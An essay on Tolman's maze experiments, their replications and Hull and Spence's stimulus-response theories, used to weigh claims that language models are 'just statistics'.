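# The Fall of Behaviorism as a Precedent for "Just Statistics" Accounts of Language Models

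## Stimulus-response psychology and the "just statistics" view of language models

Behaviorism dominated American psychology for several decades before the 1960s. Its founder, John B. Watson, proposed in 1913 that psychologists study behavior instead of consciousness, imagery and other events that nobody can observe from outside. Many of his successors, who worked mostly with rats and pigeons, explained behavior as responses that training had tied to stimuli. Edward Tolman and Noam Chomsky made famous challenges to such explanations. Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran maze experiments that he read as evidence that rats learn the layout of a place. Chomsky, a linguist, attacked B. F. Skinner's account of language in a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. By the late 1960s cognitive psychology, which explains behavior by internal processes such as memory and attention, was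 taking over.

How far behaviorism fell is in dispute. Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, offered several rival explanations of its decline. One was that nobody had shown behaviorism to be wrong and young researchers simply found the new work more exciting. Roediger, himself a cognitive psychologist, added that the standard treatments for phobias and stuttering still came largely from behaviorists.

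The fall of behaviorism now comes up in arguments about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people hold that these systems are "just statistics", meaning that statistical association fully explains what they can do, with no need for knowledge, reasoning or a model of the world. Herbert Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, calls the models "stimulus-response machines" and thinks their promoters repeat behaviorism's mistake. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* uses the same history to warn against ruling out mental states in machines too quickly. The preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* suggests that Skinner was right all along.

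So the same history supports three incompatible lessons. To choose among them, we need to know what a stimulus-response explanation is and what its critics thought was wrong with it. Throughout, we judge explanations by how much they help us predict what a rat or a model will do in a new case, which is a separate question from whether either is conscious.

### One rat, one junction

A hungry rat starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, with food at the end of the left arm. At first it may turn either way. When it turns left it eats, and over many runs it turns left more often, until it hardly ever goes right.

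The stimulus is whatever reaches the rat's senses at the junction, and the response is the left turn. The food is the reinforcement, an event that follows a response and makes it more likely in similar circumstances. A stimulus-response explanation of the left turn consists of these items and the record of training, with no reference to an internal picture of the maze.

This is a good explanation, and an experimenter can test its predictions. The rat should turn left tomorrow, and the habit should weaken if the food stops coming. The rat should also turn left at a slightly different junction, because reinforcement acts on similar circumstances as well as identical ones. Psychologists use "generalization" to mean a suitable response to a case that differs from the training cases. Roitblat gives a standard laboratory example of a pigeon that has earned food by pecking an orange disc and then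 also pecks discs of similar hues.

If the experimenter then starts the rat from the opposite side of the junction, the food lies to its right. A habit of turning left will take the rat away from the food. A rat with what Tolman called a cognitive map, an internal record of how places are related, should turn right. Cases like this are the ones worth arguing about because the two explanations predict different behavior, whereas they agreed about every training run.

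### Hull, Skinner and the older idea of association

"Behaviorism" is a loose label. Abramson (2013) complains in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* that textbooks present only its most extreme versions and ignore the differences among its schools. The most important distinctions for this argument are between Clark Hull's theory, Skinner's program and associationism.

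Hull wanted a theory with mechanisms. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioral testing, summarizes his central idea as a chain in which deprivation produces a need, the need generates a drive, and the drive sets off actions that promote survival. Between stimulus and response Hull placed "intervening variables", quantities such as the strength of a habit, which the experimenter cannot see and has to infer from things like the number of reinforced runs. He was also more ambitious than his reputation suggests. Abramson points to papers in which Hull tried to explain knowledge, purpose and new combinations of behavior through habit mechanisms. Hull's theory therefore gives the rat many internal states, but nothing like a map.

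The psychologist John Staddon distinguishes Hull and Tolman, who both looked for the mechanisms underlying behavior, from Skinner, who aimed to predict and control behavior almost without theory. Skinner's basic unit was the three-term contingency of antecedent, behavior and consequence, which in the maze are the junction, the left turn and the food. His functional analysis of a behavior identifies the environmental conditions on which it depends. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on Ockham's razor, Skinner thought that inner states might clarify the relation between stimulus and response but could not alter it. He could therefore leave them out of his analysis without denying that they exist. *Verbal Behavior* extended the approach to speech, which Skinner divided into seven kinds of "verbal operant", as *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist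 Debate* (2024) recounts.

Hull and Skinner both gave stimulus-response explanations in the broad sense, since they explained responses to stimuli by past training, without appealing to an internal picture of the world. But an objection to Hull's hidden variables does not apply to Skinner, who posited none. Radick (2016), in *The Unmaking of a Modern Synthesis*, likewise distinguishes Skinner's behaviorism from the stimulus-response kind that many American linguists held in the 1950s.

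Associationism is much older and broader than behaviorism or stimulus-response theory. It is the view that learning forms and strengthens links between items, and stimulus-response theory is the version in which the items are stimuli and responses. According to *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British empiricists used association to explain why one conscious state follows another. Their links therefore joined conscious states, which Watson wanted to expel from psychology. *Associationist Theories of Thought* (Mandelbaum and Millière, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of "related though separable theses" about learning, thinking, the structure of the mind and its physical implementation. Someone can accept the claim about learning and reject the rest. An experiment that refutes Hull's theory may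 therefore leave much of associationism intact, and the fact that a neural network learns by strengthening connections does not by itself make it a stimulus-response system.

Tolman called himself a behaviorist. He put "behavior" in the title of his main book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), and Radick notes that nobody valued experiments on rats in mazes more highly. Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* argues that even Tolman's famous article on cognitive maps continued a dispute among behaviorists, and that only later readers interpreted it as a break with them. If so, the maze experiments tested one behaviorist account against another, and they are poor evidence for the simple story that behaviorism lost to something outside it.

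### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next token. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A token is the unit of text the model reads and produces, often a word or part of a word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

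Training begins with next-token prediction. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights so that, given the same text, the network would assign a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program repeats the adjustment across trillions of tokens.

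Some of what this procedure teaches is shallow. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) remarks that a system can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" with little more than a record of which word follows which. Older language models relied almost entirely on n-gram rules, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the same few preceding tokens. Current models use far more of the text. Their self-attention mechanism weighs every earlier token in the context window when processing a new one, so they can, for instance, connect "it" with a noun several sentences back.

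The network computes a probability for each possible next token. A program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text as input, and a long answer takes thousands of such steps.

Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and each answer receives a score. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out that the phrase "only trained to predict the next token" is therefore often false, although in 2025 the great majority of data and computing power still went into next-token training.

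The scores used in reinforcement learning resemble the food a rat finds at the end of a maze's left arm. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning inherited its focus on observable rewards from behaviorist psychology, and that both leave internal processes unmodeled. The parallel is weaker for next-token prediction, because the text supplies the correct token at every step, whatever the network guessed, rather than a reward that depends on what the network did. In both stages, the developers choose what counts as success but not what forms inside the network to achieve it.

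### Simple mechanism, simple explanation

Stimulus-response explanations and "just statistics" both owe much of their appeal to their simplicity. Researchers who study animal minds commonly treat reflexes and conditioning as the default. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* observes that they accept these supposedly simpler hypotheses on weaker evidence than they would demand for a more complex one that explains the facts equally well. Millière and Buckner recommend a similar default for language models, the null hypothesis that a model merely looks up stored answers. They ask what evidence would refute it, and they think enough exists.

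That is a sensible way to proceed, but "simple" has two meanings here. A mechanism is simple if it has few kinds of parts, while an explanation is simple if it needs few statements to cover the behavior. Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between parsimony and elegance, and *Simplicity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that the two typically conflict. Its example is Neptune. Positing an unseen planet added an object to the solar system, but it let astronomers explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

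The same trade-off applies to the rat. A bundle of habits is a simpler mechanism than a map. But if the rat reaches the food from many starting points, the single statement "it has learned where the food is" covers them all, while the habit account may need a separate habit for each. Primatologists have had the same argument over chimpanzees that hide their reaching from a human competitor for food. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that skeptics explain each experiment with a rule about observable behavior, and that their opponents call the result a patchwork and prefer the single hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others see. Both sides correctly claim simplicity, the skeptics in the mechanism they propose and their opponents in the number of hypotheses they need.

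An n-gram rule shows how much the two senses can differ. Its mechanism is very simple, since it only counts and then looks up the counts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a memory of five tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible contexts. Predicting the rule's output requires the table of counts as well as a description of the mechanism. The table will be blank for nearly all of those contexts, because no collection of text is large enough to fill it.

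A simple training goal does even less to establish that the trained system is simple. Hussain and colleagues joke that, by the reasoning behind "just next-token predictors", human beings are "just next-child producers". Natural selection favored reproduction, and that process produced human brains.

None of this settles whether the simpler account is true. C. Lloyd Morgan, the psychologist whose canon told researchers not to credit animals with higher faculties where lower ones suffice, conceded in 1894 that explaining clever animals by reason might look simpler. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes his answer that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The better argument for simple explanations is that a theory with more adjustable parts can fit the existing data more closely and still predict new data worse. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed a formula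 to account for this problem in the 1970s. Additions to a theory are therefore most suspect when someone makes them after seeing the result.

### Three complaints

Critics charged that stimulus-response explanations had grown long, stretched the meaning of their terms and become empty. An explanation can have any one of these faults without the others.

The complaint about length fits Hull's tradition best. Roediger mentions, as one possible reason for behaviorism's decline, that the "parameters and epicycles" of the approach Hull shared with his student Kenneth Spence had multiplied. Someone who explains maze running by habits can always add an assumption to deal with a new starting point, then another for the next one. Length alone doesn't discredit a theory, since working theories of the weather are also long. An added assumption should be judged by whether it predicts anything beyond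 the result that prompted it.

Part of Chomsky's case against Skinner, according to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate*, was that Skinner took concepts from experiments on rats and pigeons into areas where no such experiments existed. In the literal sense, a stimulus is something like a light that the experimenter switches on, and a reinforcement is a pellet that measurably raises the rate of a response. But "stimulus" can also be used loosely to mean anything in a speaker's surroundings. The meaning of "statistics" can widen in the same way, from counts of word sequences to any computation that a network performs on text.

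An explanation is empty if it would fit any outcome. Suppose the rat, starting from the far side, turns right and finds the food. Someone might reply that the junction must have resembled one where turning right had led to food before. If the only evidence for the resemblance is the turn itself, the same kind of reply could have explained a left turn. The equivalent claim about a language model is that it "must have seen something similar in training". This is often true, and a search of the training text can sometimes confirm it. But unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as similar, the claim fits any answer the model could have given.

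## What rats did in mazes, and how well the results have held up

The best-known image of the dispute is Tolman's 1948 contrast between a telephone switchboard and a map room. On the stimulus-response view, he wrote, a rat's brain works like a switchboard. Calls come in from the sense organs, switches connect them to outgoing lines, and messages go out to the muscles. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others. Hull, one of Tolman's opponents, had already made this comparison in 1943, when he described the brain as "a kind of automatic switchboard" (quoted in Delmore). Tolman instead compared the brain to a map room, where incoming signals contribute to a rough map of the surroundings and the map then determines the response.

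He distinguished strip maps, which record a single path from the animal's position to the goal, from comprehensive maps, which cover a wider area and relate places that no trained path connects. The difference matters when an experimenter blocks the usual path or moves the starting point. A chain of habits should then produce the trained movement again, or the nearest available one. A strip map would help little more, because the one path it records is no longer available. Only a comprehensive map should lead the rat to choose a new path toward the food.

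Tolman had two kinds of map to choose from, so he could explain both a rat that found the new path and a rat that missed it. To predict which would happen, he had to say beforehand which kind of map the rat would form. He did list some conditions that favor narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of the trained path, and very strong motivation or frustration. But the list fits poorly with his most famous experiment.

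### Learning without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's, published the first experiment on latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behavior until the animal has a reason to use it. Blodgett ran three groups of rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and the last from the seventh. Until then, the rats in the two delayed groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after the run. They hardly improved while the maze held no food, and kept entering blind alleys. Their errors fell steeply right after they first found food there.

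Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a 14-unit maze. They added two comparison groups, one that always found food and one that never did. Rats that first found food on the eleventh day showed the same sudden drop in errors.

Tolman thought the best experiment of this kind came from a rival laboratory. Its senior author was Kenneth Spence, whom *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes as perhaps the most prominent animal learning psychologist in the stimulus-response tradition. Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. They ran four times a day for seven days, twice to each side, and after every run the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt then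 made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the next run, most of the hungry rats chose the food side and most of the thirsty rats chose the water side, by a statistically reliable margin.

Neither turn had been rewarded more than the other during training. If reward alone strengthens a turn, there is no reason for the two groups to split, although Hull and Spence extended their theory to cover results like this. The experiment also gave a clear prediction for a new case, that a rat will change direction when its needs change, without further training.

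However, the result shows less than is often claimed. Tolman acknowledged that joining other rats after each run was itself a mild reward. Some stimulus-response theorists held that repetition strengthens a connection without any reward, so learning without food was consistent with their view. The rat also needs very little of a map, since it only has to learn that food is on the left and water on the right. Tolman conceded that latent learning experiments show nothing about how wide a map is. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that many overstated the results, telling students that the experiments had proved reinforcement unnecessary for learning and that no behavioral theory could account for them. The experiments do support a distinction between what an animal has learned and what it currently does.

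### The sunburst maze

In 1929 Karl Lashley reported that a couple of his rats, after learning a covered maze, pushed back the cover near the start, climbed out and ran straight across the top to the food. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested in 1946 whether rats would take such shortcuts.

Each rat ran across a round table, through a walled alley, and then left, right and right again to a food box. The only light in the room came from a lamp behind the box, which shone down the last stretch of the route. Training took four nights, with three trials a night, and by the end every rat had run the whole route five times (Duvelle and Grieves, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, 2026). The experimenters then blocked the alley and attached 18 straight paths to the table, spread out like the rays of the sun. Paths 9 and 10 lay on either side of the old alley, so a rat repeating its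 trained movement should have taken one of them. Path 6 ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took path 6. The experimenters counted choices among twelve paths, so by chance four or five rats would have taken it. Nine rats took path 1, at the edge of the array on the food side. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reports that only 9.5% took path 9 or 10. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where in the room the food was, as well as how to get there.

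These numbers make the choices look more decisive than they were. The experimenters counted a path only when a rat ran to its end, and the rats took an average of three and a half minutes to do so, after trying several paths. The six leftmost paths were short because the room was too small for full-length ones. If a rat chose one of these short paths, the experimenters ignored that choice and counted its second, which favored paths on the food side.

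Ritchie then tested rats from a new starting point. He trained 50 rats on a T-shaped maze for seven days, 20 trials in all, with food on one side for half and on the other for the rest. Then he rotated the table and starting path 180 degrees and added radiating paths. Within seven minutes, 42 of the 50 had run to the end of one. They did not head straight for the food, as Ritchie had predicted. Instead, 24 of the 42 chose the outermost path leading toward the correct side of the room.

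A fixed habit of turning left or right would have taken the rats to the wrong side of the room, so this is evidence against the simplest stimulus-response account. Tolman counted it as evidence for a fairly broad map, good enough to pick out a side of the room, but he did so after the precise prediction had failed. The rats could also have used a more ordinary cue. Ritchie found in other tests that a lit wall influenced the rats' choices, and that without it they showed no preference for any path.

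### Eighty years of replications

Other researchers soon tried and failed to replicate the sunburst result. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan built a close copy of the maze and followed the same training procedure. Kim reports that none of their rats took path 6, the shortcut, while 37.5% took path 9 or 10. Tolman's team had suggested that the rats that missed the shortcut needed more practice, so Gentry and colleagues gave another group nine extra trials. Again, no rat took path 6.

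A year later Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats on a maze with eight choice points until they made almost no errors. This time the trained route left the table in the opposite direction from the food. When the experimenters blocked that route, 52.5% of the rats chose a path right beside it, which led away from the food, and only 5% took the shortcut.

Duvelle and Grieves gathered all the published sunburst studies they could find. These 13 studies, including the original, contained 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. When a paper reported the choices only in a graph, they measured them from it. For each experiment, they simulated random choices 1,000 times to see what chance would produce. They then classified the experiment by the kind of path its subjects chose most, if the preference was stronger than chance.

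| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Beside the blocked route | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| Shortcut toward the goal | 17% |
| Some other path with no special feature | 13% |
| Outermost path | 6% |
| Path related to a light or similar cue | 6% |

The 17% figure is a generous count, because the reviewers counted a tie between a shortcut and another kind of path as a shortcut. The successes include the original experiment, a group of four blind rats, and a rat experiment whose author could not repeat the effect later in the same study. None of the six studies from the 20 years after 1946 found a preference for the shortcut. Experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the true rate may be lower still.

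Kim argues that stimulus-response theory explains behavior in this maze better than a cognitive map does. The largest category of results supports that view, since these rats chose the paths beside the alley, which were the closest match to the one they had learned to take. But this happened in only about a third of the experiments. Gentry's group also found that untrained rats favored the same central paths, so past reinforcement cannot fully explain the preference. In more than a quarter of the experiments, the rats showed no preference. Either theory would have predicted the wrong result in most of the experiments.

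The 1946 result remains unexplained. Nineteen rats, where chance predicts four or five, is hard to attribute to luck. Duvelle and Grieves considered the breed of the rats, their 18 days of earlier practice in another maze, the scoring rules and possible scent trails, but none of these explained why the later studies came out differently. They also suggested that the rats' home cages may have been in the room. Soon after the 1946 experiment, Ritchie discovered that rats in another of the laboratory's mazes were using their cages to orient themselves, but nobody knows whether the rats in the sunburst maze did the same.

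### The light by the food box

The best-known objection is that the lamp stayed behind the food's old position during the test. An animal can reach a goal by walking toward a landmark close to it, called a beacon, without knowing anything about the layout. A rat heading for the lamp would therefore have looked very much like one taking a shortcut.

Tolman and his colleagues anticipated this. They argued that a rat drawn by the lamp should have chosen paths 5 and 7 nearly as often as path 6, because all three led roughly toward it, but few rats took 5 or 7. That result is also hard to explain if the rats had a map. Gentry's group pointed out that rats with a map should have clustered around path 6. The paths were only ten degrees apart, so any slight error in the map would have sent some rats down the neighboring paths.

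Later rat experiments weaken Delmore's view that the lamp is a much more obvious explanation than an internal map. Several teams moved the lamp before the test, and their rats did not follow it. In Gentry's 1948 maze, the lamp stood near the food, and most rats walked away from both. The original experimenters never moved their lamp, so nobody can rule out that their rats were heading for it, but rats in this kind of maze do not usually behave as if they were using a lamp as a guide.

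In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people instead of rats, asking 60 volunteers to find a packet of crisps in a virtual version of the maze. After seven runs along the trained route, the volunteers faced the blocked alley and 18 new corridors. Twenty of them had a light near the goal during both training and testing, as in 1946. Another 20 had only even lighting throughout. For the remaining 20, the light moved to the opposite side before the test.

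With the light in its original place, 20% of people chose path 6, and the median choice fell between paths 6 and 7. With no distinctive light, one person in 20 chose path 6, and the median was path 9, beside the old alley. The median was also path 9 when the light moved, so people in that group did not simply walk toward it. A stable light clearly helped, though a map built from the turns and distances of the route should have worked without one.

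When asked, most of the volunteers drew a fairly accurate plan of the maze, but the quality of a person's drawing had almost no relation to the path that person had chosen. Wilson and Wilson suspect that people worked out the plan only when asked for it. The missed shortcuts may also have a simpler explanation. When the volunteers pointed to the goal, they were off by about 30 degrees on average, which is the angle between path 6 and path 9. A rough sense of direction could easily leave someone three corridors off, so the sunburst maze may require more precision than a useful map needs.

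### Places, turns and the brain

An easier test is to start the rat from the opposite side of a single junction, as in the earlier T-maze example. Psychologists call it response learning if the rat repeats its trained turn, and place learning if it goes back to where the food was. In a related 1946 experiment, Tolman's team found that rats learned to go to a fixed place much faster than to make a fixed turn, and concluded that place learning was more basic. Researchers at other laboratories disagreed, and the argument lasted about a decade.

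According to Goodman's *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), the argument ended when researchers recognized that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the rat can see and how aroused it is. Rats are more likely to learn places in surroundings with many landmarks and turns in bare ones. Tolman predicted much the same thing, listing too few cues and too much repetition among the conditions that produce narrow strip maps. By that standard, a dim room with a single lamp was a poor choice for the sunburst experiment, because his theory, applied strictly, would have predicted strip maps there.

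Place learning and response learning also rely on different parts of the brain, the first mainly on the hippocampus and the second mainly on the dorsolateral striatum. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus holds a cognitive map, and place cells are now central to that idea. They are better evidence for an internal record of places than anything Tolman had, because they show that the rat's brain keeps track of where the rat is, which a list of stimuli and responses leaves out.

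It does not make the sunburst shortcut result more credible. Nobody has recorded place cells in that maze, and Duvelle and Grieves expect that many would change their firing locations when the experimenter swapped one layout for another. Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube did record head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, yet the four rats took the shortcut in only one of 16 tests. An animal's brain can hold accurate information that the animal does not use to choose a path, and researchers testing language models have to allow for the same possibility.

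*Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals* (Dudchenko and Grieves, 2013) describes a set of experiments that show more clearly what rats can do with their knowledge. Eight rats made 110 training runs through a series of connected boxes. When the experimenters blocked the route and opened three new ones, the rats showed no preference for the one that led directly to the food. Further training, with platforms that the rats could see from one another, did not help. In a final experiment with 11 new rats, some had explored the shortcut beforehand without any reward, and only those rats took it. They showed latent learning, because they had learned a route without food and used it when it became useful, but no rat in these experiments worked out a route it had never walked.

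### Had Tolman left behaviorism?

Delmore's argument that the 1948 article did not break with behaviorism depends on reading Tolman's cognitive map as a psychologist's tool for setting out the causes that come between stimulus and response, not as a picture in the rat's head. Tolman disagreed with behaviorists such as Watson and Hull because he thought they had tied psychology too closely to nerves and muscles. As early as 1922, he had called for "a behaviorism which shall be not a mere physiology."

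Several facts support this. The article began as a lecture for a general audience, an odd place to announce a new science of the mind. Tolman rarely mentioned cognitive maps for the rest of his career, and in 1959 he still described his theoretical terms as "merely an aid to thinking". In 1949 he published a diagram labeled "Cognitive Map" that shows a frustrated person's routes to sex and social approval and contains no physical places. Two psychologists who reviewed his work in 1954 interpreted the maps as metaphors.

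Delmore's argument is weakest on Tolman's own wording. Tolman wrote in 1948 that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain" and determines the response. Delmore replies, correctly, that "field map" was already Tolman's name for a type of explanatory diagram, but that meaning doesn't fit a map in the rat's brain. Tolman may not have held a settled view, but his later statements at least make it hard to claim that the maze results led him to abandon behaviorism.

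Judging by the dates, the shortcut result probably did not lead anyone else to abandon behaviorism either. Gentry's failed replications were in print by 1948. Interest in cognitive maps then declined and did not revive until the 1970s, when cognitive psychology was already well established. The revival made the original experiment famous, but the failed replications stayed obscure. By 2025, other works had cited Tolman's 1948 article more than 4,000 times, while half of the twelve published replication studies had fewer than ten citations each.

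## How stimulus-response theory was extended to explain the maze results

The plain stimulus-response account does not easily explain why a rat stops entering blind alleys as soon as it finds food, or how it heads for the food from a new starting point. Hull, Spence and others added to the account to explain these results, and critics complained that it had grown too long. Whether it was longer than an account based on maps depends on how much behavior both must explain.

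### Counting habits and links

Suppose an experimenter trains a rat to run from one corner of a five-by-five grid of places to the opposite corner, with each place joined to those directly beside, above and below it. The shortest route takes eight moves, so a list of trained responses needs eight entries. A map of the grid has 40 links, 20 across and 20 up and down, and using it requires a search procedure to find a route from those links. For the trained route, the list of responses is shorter than the map and search procedure.

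If the rat can start at any of the 25 places and the food can be at any other, there are 25 × 24 = 600 combinations of start and goal. The list needs only a first move for each combination, because that move takes the rat to a new place with its own entry. The map still needs only 40 links.

| Behavior to cover | Entries in the response list | Links in the map |
|---|---|---|
| One trained route | 8 | 40 |
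| Any start, one goal | 24 | 40 |
| Any start, two goals | 48 | 40 |
| Any start, any goal | 600 | 40 |

The list is the longer of the two only when there is a second goal. In many of the maze experiments the food was always in one place, so the list's length alone is a weak objection to explaining the results by habits.

These counts of entries do not fully measure complexity. They leave out the search procedure and ignore regularities that could shorten either account. In an open grid, for example, a rat that could tell rows from columns would need only one rule, to move to the goal's row and then along it. The counts also leave out how the rat learns the entries. It can learn all 40 links by walking each one once, whereas most of the 600 first moves would need separate training unless some further principle supplied them.

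Adding such a principle lengthens a theory. We can call the addition a productive extension if it implies results other than the one that prompted it, and a patch if it fits only that result.

### Hull's separate factor for reward

In his 1936 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Hull asked about the principles behind adaptive behavior, "Are these principles many or are they few?" His own list grew from 16 postulates in his 1943 book to 18 in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, which he wrote in 1949. He kept an equation as long as its consequences agreed with experiments. When it failed, he looked for a revision that would predict the result it had missed without losing the earlier successes.

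This method allows patches, because a revision doesn't have to predict anything new. But many of the postulates were precise enough that they could be proved wrong. According to one, hunger peaks after about 59 hours without food and fades almost to nothing by about 100. Another made the system easier to defend by letting the constants in the equations vary between species, individuals and states of the same individual.

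The most important revision for latent learning concerned the size of the reward. The online textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* compares the two versions. In 1943, leaving inhibition aside, the strength of a response was

D × H

where D is drive, such as hunger, and H is the strength of the habit. Habit grew with the number of rewarded trials, N, according to H = 1 − 10^(−iN). Hull measured the learning rate i in one experiment as 0.0305. Larger rewards produced stronger habits, and a habit, once formed, never weakened.

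With those numbers, a rat has a habit strength of 0.54 if it found food on all 11 runs, but only 0.07 if it first found food on the eleventh. The second rat should therefore start improving about as slowly as a beginner, but in the latent learning experiments, such rats improved almost at once.

According to the chapter, however, what moved Hull to add the new factor was an experiment by Leo Crespi. Rats whose reward fell from 64 pellets to 16 immediately responded less vigorously, which a habit that never weakens cannot explain. Rats whose reward rose from 4 pellets to 16 improved faster than the growth of a habit allowed. Hull therefore dropped reward size from the equation for habit and gave it a factor of its own, K, for incentive. The 1952 formula was

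D × K × V × H

where V is the intensity of the stimulus. K was already in the 1949 list. So was a fifth factor for delay of reward, which Hull expected to derive from his other postulates.

The later version of Hull's theory can partly explain latent learning, so *The Nature of Reinforcement* goes too far in still treating it as a direct contradiction of the theory. In the later version, reward size no longer affects habit, so a trivial reward at the end of each early run, perhaps just getting out of the maze, can build a habit as fast as a full meal does. When food finally appears, K rises sharply and performance rises with it. Hull made this addition to explain the effects of changing the number of pellets, and it was a productive extension because it also helps to explain the latent learning curve.

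The trivial reward is an ad hoc assumption if the only evidence for it is that the rats learned. An experimenter would have to show separately that leaving a maze is enough to teach a rat a turn. The multiplication is also a problem. K depends on the weight of the food, so if a rat has never found any, K is zero and so is the whole product. Taken literally, the formula implies that the unfed rats had no learned tendency to run.

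### Chewing before the food arrives

Hull's other major addition was meant to explain how a rat could behave as if it expected food. *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the mechanism step by step.

When the rat reaches the food, it salivates, chews and swallows. After several runs, the sights and smells of the maze begin to set off fragments of this behavior before the rat arrives. Hull called such a fragment a fractional anticipatory goal response. Because it is a muscle movement, the rat can feel it, and that feeling is a stimulus that triggers the next stretch of running. This brings the rat to a new part of the maze, where other sights and smells set off another fragment, and so on until the rat reaches the food. The page describes this explanation as "wildly complex" for what looks like a simple sequence.

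The idea can still be tested, because salivation and chewing are observable. An experimenter can check whether they begin before the animal reaches the food and whether preventing them disrupts the run. The idea would no longer be testable in this way if its defenders, after finding no chewing, said that the movements were too small to detect.

The mechanism alone does not explain the latent learning curve, because the fragments of eating spread back through the maze only with repeated feeding, and the feeling of chewing would still have to become associated with each correct turn. The behavior of the rats in Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze is even harder to explain, because they were not hungry during training. We would have to assume that seeing food they did not want still triggered some part of the eating response.

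Spence gave the mechanism a different job. In his version, as UTEP's *Kenneth Spence* explains, practice strengthens a habit without any reward, and the anticipatory eating responses determine K. His formula was

H × (D + K) − I

where I is inhibition. Because Spence added D and K instead of multiplying them, a hungry rat can run a maze in which it has never found food.

Suppose a rat has made the correct turn at a junction ten times and entered the blind alley five times over ten unfed runs. If we borrow Hull's equation for habit and count every turn as practice, the two habits have strengths of about 0.5 and 0.3. With drive (D) at 1 and incentive (K) at 0, the correct turn leads by 0.2. If finding food raises K to 1, the lead doubles to 0.4, although neither habit has changed. Hull and Spence both assumed that response strengths fluctuate and that the rat makes whichever response is strongest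 at that moment. Doubling the lead should therefore reduce errors quickly, which gives the right shape of curve without assuming that the rat has a map of the maze.

In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1937), Tolman had already objected that rats in these experiments learn even when they do not make the correct response appreciably more often than the wrong one. Spence's defenders could answer that a rat must eventually take the correct path to finish a run, whereas it can skip a blind alley. But if the rat enters the blind alley on every run, the two habits are equally strong, and K would have to favor the correct side for some other reason. The practice account therefore implies that rats should be slowest to give up the blind alleys they have entered most often.

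Philip Jensen's thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, is evidence against giving practice so large a role. In one of its three studies, whose design Jensen admitted was not entirely clear, frequency mattered much less than the rats' growing avoidance of blind alleys. That result fitted neither a reward theory nor a cognitive one. One of the other two studies caused difficulties for reward theories, and the other for cognitive theories. Jensen preferred elicitation theory, a stimulus-response theory in which a stimulus comes to control whatever response is consistently drawn out in its presence.

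Spence's version, unlike Hull's, can explain an experiment by John Seward and Nissim Levy without a new assumption. They placed trained rats directly in the goal box without the usual food, and the rats later stopped running sooner. Hull's account of extinction requires the animal to make the response it is learning to stop, but these rats did not run to the empty box. In Spence's version, the anticipatory eating responses should weaken in the empty box, which lowers K and therefore running.

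In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen reviews textbooks published from 1948 to 2004, including 21 that appeared after 1998. He objects to those that present a cognitive map as the only possible explanation of latent learning, and to those that present Skinner as a stimulus-response associationist who thought learning required reinforcement. Jensen is right that behaviorists had another explanation, since Spence's theory could account for the main curve. But Blodgett had published that curve in 1929, so the theory was fitting a known result, which is easier than predicting one.

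### Curiosity as a reward

Another explanation was that exploring the empty maze is itself rewarding. In Robert Butler's experiments, monkeys learned responses that let them look into a laboratory or out at a parking lot. If such views can be rewarding, exploring a new maze might be too, and the unfed rats would have had reinforcement all along.

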